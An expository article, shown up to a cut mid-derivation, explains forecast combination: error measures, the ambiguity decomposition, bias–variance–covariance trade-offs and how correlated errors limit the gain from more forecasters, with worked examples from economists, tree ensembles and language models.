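# Diversity among forecasters: why it improves combined forecasts and how to build it

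## Experts, forecasts and ways of combining them

Forecast combination means computing one forecast from the forecasts of several sources. A central bank might average the inflation forecasts of forty economists, and a grid operator might average the electricity demand forecasts of a dozen models. The combined forecast is usually more accurate than the typical individual forecast, and occasionally more accurate than any of them. The size of the improvement depends heavily on diversity, meaning how the forecasters differ from one another.

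In the literature, an expert is any source of forecasts, whether or not it has expertise. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, sort forecasting models into statistical, mechanistic and judgmental ones. Roughly, these are a regression on past data, a simulation of how a disease spreads, and a person's opinion. All of these can serve as experts, and so can much simpler sources. A random forest is a machine-learning method that averages hundreds of regression trees, each a short series of splits in the data. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, count each tree as an expert. A language model that gives the chance of an election result is also an expert. An ensemble is a set of experts whose forecasts are combined.

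Experts can give a point forecast, which is a single number for an unknown quantity (demand at noon tomorrow will be 60 gigawatts), or a probability forecast, which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. A probability forecast is one number between 0 and 1 for a yes/no question and a distribution for a quantity. Taking the mean or median of a distribution turns it into a point forecast, but a point forecast alone doesn't show how unsure the expert is. Early work dealt mostly with point forecasts, in part because, as McAndrew and colleagues note, they are easier to get from people.

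### Scoring a forecast

An expert's error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 105 against an outcome of 100 has an error of +5 and a squared error of 25. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors over many occasions. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in the same units as the forecast. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 1 and 7 give an RMSE of 5, although their average size is 4.

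That property can distort comparisons across quantities of different sizes. In the M-competition, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 1001 time series, and the statistician Zellner later declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. According to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Chatfield reexamined the data and found that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little effect.

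The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, avoids this by dividing the size of each error by the outcome. Missing by 10 on outcomes of 100 and 200 gives errors of 10% and 5%, so the MAPE is their average, 7.5%. Most textbooks recommended it, according to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, and it was the main measure in the M-competition. One problem is that it is undefined when an outcome is zero. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that different forecasts score best on different measures. An expert who wants a low squared error should report the mean of her distribution, while one who wants a low absolute error should report the median. A forecast tuned to one measure can therefore score poorly on another even if the forecaster made no mistake.

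For yes/no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared error with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Lower is better, though some writers add a minus sign, which reverses this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, even though some of the answers may have been in their training data. The site's human community scored 0.084. Because the Brier score is a squared error, any algebraic result about the squared error of an average also applies to averaged probabilities.

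### Mean, median and weights

Suppose three experts forecast 90, 100 and 140. Their simple mean is 110. Their median, the middle forecast, is 100, and it would stay at 100 if the highest forecast were 1,000. Ignoring extremes in this way helps when they are mistaken, but the extreme forecaster may know something the others don't. The evidence does not settle whether the mean or the median is better. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, cite studies that favour the mean, studies that favour the median, and one that found no significant difference. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, is a compromise between the two.

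A weighted mean gives each expert a share of the combined forecast, and the shares normally add up to one. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three forecasts above combine to 103. Past performance is the obvious basis for choosing weights. One old rule makes them inversely proportional to past squared error, so that an expert with an average squared error of 10 gets twice the weight of an expert with 20. More complex rules also account for how the experts' errors move together. In practice the simple mean is surprisingly hard to beat, because weights estimated from a limited record contain errors. To see how much better weighting could have done, researchers sometimes compare a combination with an oracle, which is the best expert or the best fixed set of weights, chosen after the outcomes are known.

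### Bias, variance and error correlation

The effect of averaging forecasts depends on three properties of the experts' errors. The table shows the errors of two hypothetical experts on four occasions and the error of the simple mean of their forecasts.

| Occasion | Expert A's error | Expert B's error | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| 3 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
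| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average error | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Average squared error | 9 | 5 | 1.5 |

An expert's bias is their average error. Averaging forecasts also averages their biases. Expert A forecasts too high by 2 on average and expert B has no bias, so the mean of their forecasts has a bias of 1. Averaging therefore removes bias only when the experts lean in opposite directions. Spiro's three language models all leaned towards "yes", by about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.14, so the mean of their forecasts would still lean that way by about 0.11.

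Variance measures how much an expert's forecast would vary around its own average given different data or luck. A regression fitted to another decade would give somewhat different numbers, as would a neural network with another random starting point or a person forecasting on another day. We can rarely observe these alternative forecasts, so we use the spread of the expert's actual errors around their average as a stand-in. It is imperfect because it also includes the unpredictability of the outcomes. Subtracting A's bias of 2 from each of A's errors leaves +3, −3, +1 and −1, whose squares average 5. Adding the squared bias of 4 gives A's average squared error of 9. B's spread is also 5, which accounts for all of B's average squared error.

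Error correlation is how closely two experts' errors move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the average product of the two experts' deviations from their own average errors, divided by the product of the standard deviations of their errors. Here the products are −9, −9, +1 and +1, which average −4. The standard deviations multiply to 5, so the correlation is −0.8. When A's error is unusually high, B's tends to be low, and the mean of their forecasts has an average squared error of 1.5, far below that of either expert.

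If the sign of every one of B's errors were reversed, B would still have no bias and an average squared error of 5. But the correlation would now be +0.8, and the average squared error of the mean would rise from 1.5 to 5.5, making it less accurate than B alone.

### Where the idea came from

*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) traces the idea of pooling estimates to Laplace, who derived a formula for combining two estimates in 1818 but abandoned it because it required knowing how the errors were distributed. In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition and found that the median guess was within nine pounds of the actual weight. Psychologists took up the subject in the 1920s, after Gordon asked people to rank objects by weight and found that the averaged rankings were at least as good as the best individual's. After some twenty years of debate, the conclusion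 was that her result was statistical and had nothing to do with psychology. The field's central finding can fairly be described the same way.

Forecasters usually date their own literature on combining forecasts from a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, reprinted in Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001). Bates and Granger observed that most people who have two forecasts of the same thing try to find out which is better and discard the other. They argued that this is a mistake if the aim is a good forecast, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some information that the other lacks. Their example used two forecasts of the number of miles flown by airline passengers in each month of 1953. One came from exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent months the most weight, and the other from a Box-Jenkins model, which uses patterns in the series' past. *Corrected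 Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly errors. The two forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, while their simple average had one of 150, a fifth below the better of the two.

The improvement came from errors that offset each other. In July one forecast missed by 24 in one direction and the other by 10 in the opposite direction, so the average missed by only 7. In November both missed by 12 on the same side, and so did the average. The two forecasts fell on opposite sides of the outcome in only five months out of twelve, and the correlation of their errors over the year was about 0.55. Much of the error was therefore common to both, and averaging did not remove it. Liu and Vasnev also noticed that the errors of the average ran in streaks. Subtracting half of each month's error from the next month's forecast, so that a forecast that was too high lowers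 the one after it, reduces the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than combining had achieved. Twelve months of one series are weak evidence, but they found that a similar correction often helped with American economic surveys too.

Bates and Granger then weighted forecasts by their past errors, and others extended the method to larger sets. When Newbold and Granger reported a large comparison of methods in 1974, several discussants objected that if adding a second forecast improves on a model, the model must have been wrong. They were right, but the case for combining is that nobody has the correct model. In 1989 Clemen listed over 200 works and called the results "virtually unanimous" in favour of combining. Wang and colleagues found that in 2021 nearly 14% of all forecasting papers in the Web of Science database concerned combinations. In the M4 competition, which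 tested methods on 100,000 series, five of the top six entries combined forecasts in some way.

Researchers in different fields did much of this work in parallel. In 1961, Stone proposed taking a weighted average of experts' probability distributions, called an opinion pool, and machine-learning researchers later developed their own ensemble methods. McAndrew and colleagues complain that different fields use different names for the same ideas, so that a plain average is called "equal-weighting", "unweighted" or "50-50 weighting". Inconsistent use of the word "diversity" has caused worse problems.

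### Three meanings of diversity

An ensemble is sometimes called diverse because its members have different backgrounds, use different methods or see different data. To achieve this kind of diversity, Wang and colleagues recommend mixing statistical, machine-learning and judgmental forecasts, or drawing on separate sources of information. Bates and Granger had already distinguished between cases where one forecast uses variables that the other ignores and cases where the two make different assumptions about how the variables are related. They warned that combining forecasts, particularly ones that differ in their assumptions, does not necessarily beat using the better one.

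Elsewhere, "diversity" means disagreement among the forecasts themselves. The standard measure is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. For example, forecasts of 90 and 110 have a diversity of 100. This measure is useful in practice because one can compute it before the outcome is known.

Finally, diversity can mean that the experts make different errors. Researchers often measure this by error correlation, where lower correlation means more diversity. They can calculate it only once the outcomes are known.

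People with different backgrounds often disagree, and people who disagree often make different mistakes, but neither is guaranteed. Spiro's three language models came from three rival companies, yet the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Some of that correlation was unavoidable, because two experts who both sensibly say 0.6 will both be too low if the event happens and too high if it does not. Even so, using models from three companies did not provide three independent opinions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also found highly correlated predictions among many frontier models, so the problem is not limited to older models.

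Experts can also disagree without their errors cancelling out. Suppose the outcome is 100. Experts who say 90 and 110 disagree by 20, and their mean is exactly right. Experts who say 110 and 130 also disagree by 20, but their mean is 120, twice as far off as the better of the two forecasts. In both cases, the squared error of the mean is 100 lower than the experts' average squared error, because this reduction depends only on how far apart the two forecasts are. The second pair's average squared error was much larger to begin with. For this reason, *Forecast with Forecasts* (2020) claims that more diversity means a lower combined error only when the ensembles being compared have members with the same average error. The condition is needed because adding someone who is badly wrong can also increase disagreement.

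The gain from combining experts of a given accuracy depends on how far their errors offset one another. Varied backgrounds, varied methods and disagreement can help produce offsetting errors, but they don't improve a forecast if the experts still err in the same direction. Anyone building an ensemble therefore needs to know how much a given amount of diversity improves accuracy, at what point more diversity stops helping, and how to obtain experts whose errors differ without making each expert less accurate.

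## How disagreement lowers the error of an average

An exact formula shows how much averaging reduces squared error. On any single occasion, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the experts minus their diversity. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this formula for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994). They called the diversity term "ambiguity", so the formula is usually called the ambiguity decomposition.

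Suppose three experts forecast 90, 110 and 130, and the outcome is 100. Their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. Their mean forecast is 110, and the forecasts lie 20, 0 and 20 away from it, so the diversity is the average of 400, 0 and 400, or 266.7. Subtracting the diversity from the average squared error gives 366.7 − 266.7 = 100, which is the squared error of the mean forecast.

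The proof takes a few lines. Write f for an expert's forecast, m for the mean of the forecasts and y for the outcome. Each expert's error is the expert's distance from the mean plus the mean's own error:

f − y = (f − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(f − y)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Averaging both sides over the experts turns the left side into the average squared error and the first term on the right into the diversity. The last term is the same for every expert, so it doesn't change. The middle term disappears because the distances f − m add up to zero by the definition of a mean. The average squared error is therefore the diversity plus the squared error of the mean, and subtracting the diversity from both sides gives the formula.

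The proof requires no assumptions about the experts, who can be biased, copy one another or know nothing about the subject. The formula also holds for a weighted mean, as long as the weights sum to one and all three terms use the same weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three forecasts above combine to 104, and the formula gives 16 = 260 − 244.

If three forecasts are 90, 110 and 130, their average squared error will be at least 266.7 whatever the outcome, because the squared error of their mean can't be negative. Strong disagreement therefore guarantees large errors on average, but experts who agree may still all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training data. They trained five networks on a simple square wave, adding one example at a time. The networks learned it better when each new example was the one, out of 800 random candidates, on which they disagreed most.

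Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls the same formula the "diversity prediction theorem", in which crowd error equals average error minus diversity. For the ox whose weight Galton's crowd guessed, he gives the numbers as 0.6 = 2,956.0 − 2,955.4. The guesses had an RMSE of about 54 pounds, and their mean missed by less than one pound. The theorem doesn't explain why the guesses centred on the right weight, which disagreement alone could not ensure. If every guess had been 100 pounds heavier, the diversity would still have been 2,955.4, but the mean would have missed by about 100 pounds.

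### Forecasts on opposite sides of the outcome

If one of two forecasts is too high and the other too low, their errors partly cancel in the mean. Larrick and Soll, in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), call this bracketing.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, give an example in which the true value is 100. Two judges who say 110 and 120 miss by 10 and 20, or 15 on average, and their mean of 115 also misses by 15. If the second judge says 80 instead, they still miss by 10 and 20, but their mean of 95 misses by only 5.

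With absolute error, the mean of two forecasts beats the average judge only when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the outcome. With squared error, averaging can also help when both forecasts are too high. If the outcome is 100, judges who say 110 and 120 have an average squared error of 250, while the squared error of their mean is 225. Forecasts of 110 and 80 also have an average squared error of 250, but the squared error of their mean is only 25.

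Herzog and Hertwig show that averaging a first forecast with a second reduces its error if the second lies between the first and a point three times as far from the outcome on the other side. If the first forecast is 110 and the outcome is 100, any second forecast between 70 and 110 will help. At 70 the mean is 90, which misses by 10, just as the first forecast did. The mean therefore beats both forecasts only if they fall on opposite sides of the outcome and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. So averaging in a noticeably worse expert's forecast can still improve on a better expert's, provided that the two err in opposite directions.

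Two forecasts often fail to bracket the true value, as the two airline forecasts from 1953 showed. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events. The guesses of two different students bracketed the true date only 17.6% of the time, yet averaging them still reduced the error by about 7%. When the same student answered a question twice, the two guesses bracketed the date 7.9% of the time, and averaging them reduced the error by only 0.3%.

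In experiments by Larrick and Soll, many participants wrongly believed that the mean of two judges' estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge. The mistake was less common when bracketing was frequent or easy to see.

### What the formula does not show

The ambiguity decomposition compares the mean with the average expert, which may be a low standard. In the first example, the mean of 110 missed by 10, as did two of the three experts. Had the third expert said 160 instead of 130, the mean would have been 120, twice as far off as either of the other two experts. Diversity would have risen from 266.7 to 866.7, but the average squared error would have risen more, from 366.7 to 1,266.7.

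For this reason the theorem is a poor argument for deferring to the crowd. The essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* criticizes people who use it that way. Someone with good evidence that she forecasts better than most can't use the theorem to decide whether to replace her own forecast with the mean.

Making the experts disagree more does not improve a combined forecast unless it also changes the mean. If we move the outer two of the forecasts 90, 110 and 130 apart by 10 each, to 80 and 140, the mean is still 110. Diversity rises from 266.7 to 600, but the average squared error rises by the same amount, from 366.7 to 700, so the error of the combined forecast stays the same. This is true of any change that leaves the mean where it was.

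More disagreement helps if the experts stay as accurate as before. Suppose the expert who said 110 had said 90, missing by 10 in the other direction. The average squared error would still be 366.7, but diversity would rise to 355.6 and the squared error of the mean would fall from 100 to 11.1. Suppose instead that the expert who said 130 had said 100. Diversity would fall to 66.7, but the mean would be exactly right because that expert was more accurate.

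Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that more ambiguity, their term for disagreement, improves the combined forecast "while not increasing individual generalization errors", a condition that is hard to meet. In one experiment they tried to make five networks differ by withholding a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each, which left each network 160 to learn from. They expected the extra disagreement to outweigh the loss of accuracy, but the ensemble's error was the same as when every network saw all the data. Other set-ups gave widely varying results, some better and some worse. The comparison may overstate how well training on all the data worked, because they counted only ensembles in which at least four of the five networks had learned properly, and about half of the runs without withheld examples failed completely.

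*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of mathematical arguments for diversity, points out that ability and diversity have asymmetric roles in Page's theorem. The theorem subtracts diversity, which is never negative, from the average squared error, so the average squared error is an upper limit on the squared error of the mean. Making the experts accurate enough therefore guarantees an accurate mean, but the mean can be arbitrarily wrong at any level of diversity.

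### Bias, variance and covariance

The ambiguity decomposition describes one occasion at a time. To decide which experts to combine, we need to know what happens on average, over the different data and luck the experts might have had. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, worked this out for the mean of several models. Leaving aside the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which no expert can remove, the expected squared error of the mean of M experts is

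(average bias)² + (1/M) × average variance + (1 − 1/M) × average covariance

The first term is the square of the experts' average bias, so it is zero if their positive and negative biases cancel out. The second is their average variance divided by their number, M. The third contains the average covariance between the errors of different experts. Dividing a pair's covariance by the product of their standard deviations gives their error correlation. As M grows, the second term shrinks and the third approaches the full average covariance, so shared errors limit how accurate a large group can be.

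In the earlier table, the hypothetical experts A and B had biases of +2 and 0, a variance of 5 each, and a covariance of −4. The formula gives the mean of their forecasts an average squared error of 1² + 5/2 − 4/2 = 1.5. If all of B's errors had the opposite sign, the covariance would be +4 and the average squared error would be 5.5.

### Bias, variance and diversity

Diversity doesn't appear in the covariance formula. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, put it there by taking expectations of the ambiguity decomposition instead. The average squared error of the individual experts splits into bias and variance in the usual way, and the diversity term stays as it is. Again leaving out the noise in the outcome, the expected squared error of the mean is

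average squared bias + average variance − expected diversity

This formula squares each expert's bias before averaging, so opposite biases don't cancel in the first term. The diversity term includes any benefit from their cancelling. The variance term is the average variance, not divided by the number of experts. The diversity term is always subtracted, whereas covariance can be positive or negative. For A and B, the two formulas divide the same error differently.

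| Experts | Formula | Bias term | Variance term | Last term | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Covariance | 1 | 2.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| A and B | Diversity | 2 | 5 | −5.5 | 1.5 |
| A and B reversed | Covariance | 1 | 2.5 | +2 | 5.5 |
| A and B reversed | Diversity | 2 | 5 | −1.5 | 5.5 |

In the second row the diversity, 5.5, is larger than the average variance, 5. The average variance, which Wood and colleagues in some places describe as an upper limit on diversity, is a limit only if all the experts would give the same forecast on average, over all the data and luck they might have had. Networks of one design, or trees that follow one procedure on random samples of the same data, meet this condition. If experts have different biases, their average forecasts differ, and Wood and colleagues call the spread of those averages "disparity". In general, the upper limit on diversity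 is the average variance plus the disparity. A and B have biases of +2 and 0, each 1 away from the midpoint, so their disparity is 1 and their diversity could be at most 6.

Fixed experts are the extreme case. If one person always answers 90 and another always answers 110, whatever the evidence, they have no variance and a diversity of 100, all of it disparity. This disparity helps because their biases partly or wholly offset each other. If the outcome is always 100, for example, their mean is always right. By contrast, an ensemble of experts of the same kind has the same bias as its average member, so averaging can at most remove the variance.

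Such an ensemble has a trade-off between variance and diversity. Making each member more random raises the limit on diversity but also raises the average variance. The combined forecast improves only if diversity increases by more than the total of the increase in variance and any increase in bias. Wood and colleagues conclude that we should manage this trade-off rather than maximise diversity for its own sake.

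### Experiments with trees and neural networks

Wood and colleagues measured the three terms in several experiments. The first used bagged regression trees, each trained on its own random resample of the data, to predict Californian house prices. When they added more trees of the same depth, the average bias and average variance stayed constant, as one would expect, since the hundredth tree is no better or worse than the first. Diversity rose, and all of the improvement came from it.

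When they instead fixed the number of trees at ten and let the trees grow deeper, all three terms changed. A deeper tree makes more splits, so it can fit the data more closely, but it also depends more on the particular data it was trained on. The ensemble's error then depended on the balance of the three terms, and diversity alone predicted it much less well. In separate classification experiments, the squared correlation between diversity and the ensemble's advantage over its average member was above 0.99 when only the number of trees varied, but dropped to about 0.59 when their depth varied. A diversity measure can therefore look excellent simply because the researcher varied only the size of the ensemble.

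For the house prices, a single tree of limited depth had a mean squared error of 0.47, and bagging 30 trees of the same depth lowered it to 0.35. Trees of unlimited depth have a higher variance, but bagging 30 of them gave an error of 0.30. About 0.28 of that was average bias, which here includes the noise in the prices, so diversity had cancelled nearly all of the variance. A random forest also restricts each split to a random selection of the variables, which makes the individual trees vary even more, and a forest of 30 trees had the lowest error, 0.28.

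The extra randomness helps only when there are enough trees. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, the random forest did worse than bagging when there were few trees and overtook it as their number grew. At 20 trees, the forest's classification error was about 14.5 percentage points below that of its average tree, against about 9 points for bagging. Wood and colleagues attribute the difference entirely to diversity. That reasonably explains the gain from combining, but the forest's individual trees also had more variance, so some of the extra diversity only offset the variance that the random splits had introduced.

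Wood and colleagues' comparison of neural networks shows that the more diverse of two ensembles can be the less accurate one. They bagged small networks with 20 hidden units (the internal nodes that do the network's calculations) and larger ones with 100, again on the handwritten digits. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the larger ones had much lower average bias and variance, and their ensemble was more accurate. Within each group, diversity correlated almost perfectly with the gain from adding networks (squared correlations of 0.998 and 0.992), yet using diversity to choose between the groups would have meant choosing the worse one. These experiments are small, and they were presented as illustrations of how to measure bias, variance and diversity, so they don't show that larger networks are always more accurate.

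### Other measures of error

The ambiguity decomposition in its original form requires squared error and an arithmetic mean, but a weaker result holds more widely. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), the mean does better in expectation than a forecast picked at random under any strictly convex measure of error, roughly one in which each additional unit of error adds more to the penalty than the last. If each additional unit adds less, the mean can do worse. Suppose the penalty is the square root of the absolute error and the outcome is 100. Forecasts of 100 and 116 have penalties of 0 and 4, or 2 on average, while their mean of 108 has a penalty of about 2.8. An entry on the forum LessWrong calls this the "error of crowds". Such penalties make sense when only a nearly exact answer is useful, as with the combination of a safe.

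For some other measures of error, an exact decomposition exists if we change how we combine the forecasts. The combined forecast must be the one with the smallest average distance from the experts' forecasts, with distance defined by the measure of error. For squared error, including the Brier score, this is the arithmetic mean. For log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened, Wood and colleagues show that it is a normalised geometric mean. With M experts, we multiply their probabilities for each possible outcome, take the Mth root of each product, and rescale the results to add up to one.

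In one of their examples, two experts assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 to an event. The normalised geometric mean is about 0.90, while the arithmetic mean is 0.835. The log losses are as follows.

| What happens | Average loss of the two experts | Loss of the geometric mean | Loss of the arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The event does not occur | 2.36 | 2.27 | 1.80 |

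The geometric mean beats the average expert by about 0.085 whether or not the event occurs. This margin is the diversity for log loss, and we can compute it from the forecasts alone. The arithmetic mean also always beats the average expert under log loss, but here it does so by 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.55 if it doesn't. Because its margin depends on the outcome, no measure of disagreement among the forecasts can equal it in both cases. The geometric mean isn't necessarily the better forecast. In this example it does slightly better than the arithmetic mean if the event occurs and much worse if it doesn't, and Wood and colleagues don't claim that the combination their formula requires is more accurate.

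It is less clear how many measures of error have such a decomposition. *Combining Predictors*, a thesis that also develops the method for log loss, identifies one family of error measures and proves that no others decompose in the same way. But Wood and colleagues describe the exact conditions as an open question. Their formula does not cover absolute error, for which the corresponding combination is the median, or the count of wrong answers, for which it is the majority vote.

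With majority voting, disagreement can make the ensemble worse than its average member. Suppose 60% of the experts vote yes and 40% vote no, and a wrong vote counts as an error of 1. If the answer is yes, the experts' average error is 0.4 and the majority's is 0, so disagreement lowers the error by 0.4. If the answer is no, the average error is 0.6 and the majority's is 1, so the same disagreement raises the error by 0.4. Wood and colleagues relate this to an earlier distinction between "good" diversity, where the dissenters are wrong and the majority outvotes them, and "bad" diversity, where the dissenters are right.

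Disagreement can raise or lower the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose three experts answer three yes-or-no questions. If each gets a different question wrong, every question has two correct votes, so the majority gets all three right although each expert gets only two. But if each expert gets only one question right, and a different one, every question has two wrong votes and the majority gets none right. If they had agreed completely, it would have gotten one right. When experts' errors are independent and each expert is right more than half the time, the majority is at least as accurate as its members, but real experts rarely make independent errors. Wood and colleagues prove that under any rule for combining votes, the benefit of disagreement depends on the right answer, so we can't tell from the votes alone whether disagreement is helping.

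## How correlated errors limit the gain from more experts

If experts share part of their errors, each additional expert helps less than the one before, and the error of the mean never falls below a certain level. This is easiest to see in Ueda and Nakano's formula when n experts are unbiased, their errors have the same variance v, and every pair of experts has the same error correlation r. The covariance of each pair is then rv.

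The error of the mean forecast is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n squared errors, each equal to v on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different experts' errors, each equal to rv on average. Dividing by n² gives the expected squared error of the mean:

[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same, so the squared error approaches rv. The table shows the results for v = 100.

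| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 82 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 50 | 80 |

When r is positive, we can think of each expert's error as a shared part with variance rv plus a private part with variance (1 − r)v. The private parts tend to cancel in the mean, but the shared part remains. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) points out that the variance of an equally weighted portfolio of investments has the same form. Buying shares in more companies reduces the risk from any one company but doesn't protect against a fall in the whole market.

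Adding one expert to a group of n lowers the squared error by v(1 − r)/(n(n + 1)). With v = 100 and r = 0.5, the second expert lowers it by 25, the third by 8.3 and the eleventh by less than 0.5. Whatever the correlation, five experts achieve 80% of the reduction that an unlimited number would, and ten achieve 90%. With v still at 100, an unlimited number would lower the error by 50 when r is 0.5, but by only 20 when r is 0.8.

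Negatively correlated errors would be better still, but in a large group the errors can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. If expert A's errors tend to be opposite to both B's and C's, then B and C tend to err in the same direction. If every pair among n experts has the same correlation, it can't be below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three experts and about −0.11 for ten.

All of this leaves out bias, which more experts with the same bias do nothing to reduce.

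### The effective number of experts

The mean of m independent experts has an expected squared error of v/m. Setting this equal to the squared error of n correlated experts and solving for m gives the effective number of independent experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, measured the value of correlated sources by the number of independent sources that would be equally informative. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation (r) of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. Adding more experts raises this number towards a limit of 1/r, so no number of such experts is worth more than two independent ones. The limit is 5 when r is 0.2 and 1.25 when r is 0.8. Clemen and Winkler called such upper limits "remarkably low".

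Survey statisticians call the divisor, 1 + (n − 1)r, the design effect, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits to Kish (1965). They use it when they sample people in clusters, such as households on the same street, because people in the same cluster tend to give similar answers.

Experts often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They suggest that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile.

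The effective number of experts depends on the correlation between their errors, which can be low even when their forecasts are highly correlated. Suppose several experts each report the outcome plus an independent error, and each expert's forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcomes. Any two experts' forecasts will then have a correlation of 0.81, because both follow the outcome. But their errors are independent, so averaging enough of these forecasts would make the error of the average as small as we like.

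Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts agree. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical tests or past sales, and adds some random error. The correlation between the cues was especially important, because even experts who rely on different cues will largely agree if those cues are strongly correlated.

The effective number applies to the squared error of a mean and can be badly wrong for majority votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a group in which, with some fixed probability, everyone copies a single vote, and otherwise everyone votes independently. If the probability of copying is 0.2, every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.2, so the effective number can't exceed five. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. The majority of five independent voters would be right about 68% of the time, but the majority of a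 very large group would be right about 92% of the time, because it would almost always be right when members voted independently and right 60% of the time when they copied.

### How correlated are economists' errors?

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected quarterly forecasts of the American economy since 1968, and about 40 people now take part in each survey. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used it to measure how accuracy depends on the number of forecasters. For every quarter up to the middle of 2023 and every group size from 1 to 20, they drew a random group 30,000 times and averaged its members' errors each time. They did this for forecasts of economic growth and inflation one to four quarters ahead. They then fitted v and r in the formula to the results.

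The table gives the range of their estimates over the four forecast horizons. The last two columns show the mean squared error as a percentage of a single forecaster's.

| Forecast | Error correlation | 5 forecasters | 15 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.80–0.84 | 84–87% | 82–85% |
| Inflation | 0.58–0.65 | 66–72% | 61–67% |

For forecasts one quarter ahead, these correlations make 40 growth forecasters worth about 1.2 independent ones, and 40 inflation forecasters worth about 1.7. Using 15 forecasters instead of one lowers the RMSE by about 10% for growth and 22% for inflation. Diebold and colleagues think the gain is larger for inflation because inflation is harder to model, so economists disagree more about how to forecast it.

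They conclude that five to ten forecasters provide most of the gain. This would hold for any variable, because five experts achieve 80% of the possible reduction at any correlation. The survey is more useful for showing how small the total reduction is, especially for growth.

The formula fits the survey almost perfectly, even though formal tests rejected equal error correlations across pairs of economists for both growth and inflation. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula holds for the average over all possible groups of a given size, whatever the individual variances and covariances, if v is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by v. Among ten economists who forecast in every quarter from 2010 to 2019, the covariances of the growth errors all lay within 10% of their median, but the variances and covariances of the inflation errors differed much more. A well-chosen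 group of five inflation forecasters could therefore be noticeably better than a typical group of five, and the advice to stop at five to ten applies to forecasters picked at random.

Some shared error is unavoidable, because a shock that nobody could have foreseen affects everyone's error. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, examined the case where each forecaster's error is the sum of a part common to all and a private part unrelated to anyone else's. As the group grows, the squared errors of both the simple mean and the best possible weighted mean approach the variance of the common part. In the same survey of economists, Elliott found only one negative error correlation among 1,229 pairs of growth forecasters, and few below 0.4.

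Economists also seem to share errors that they could have avoided. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, tried to remove the unforeseeable shocks. They used a simple model that predicts growth from its previous value to estimate what forecasters could have known, and measured how far each forecast was from that estimate. The correlations were still positive for every pair of forecasters, and mostly high. However, the method may overstate the correlations, because if the model's estimate is too high, every forecaster appears to have been too low.

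### Two experts of unequal accuracy

With equally accurate experts, another forecast always helps unless the correlation is 1. A less accurate expert can make the mean worse. Suppose two unbiased experts have errors with standard deviations s for the better expert and t for the weaker one, and an error correlation of r. If the weaker expert has weight w and the better one has weight 1 − w, the expected squared error of the combined forecast is

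(1 − w)²s² + w²t² + 2w(1 − w)rst

With equal weights this is (s² + t² + 2rst)/4. It is below s², the better expert's own squared error, only if

r < (3s² − t²) / (2st)

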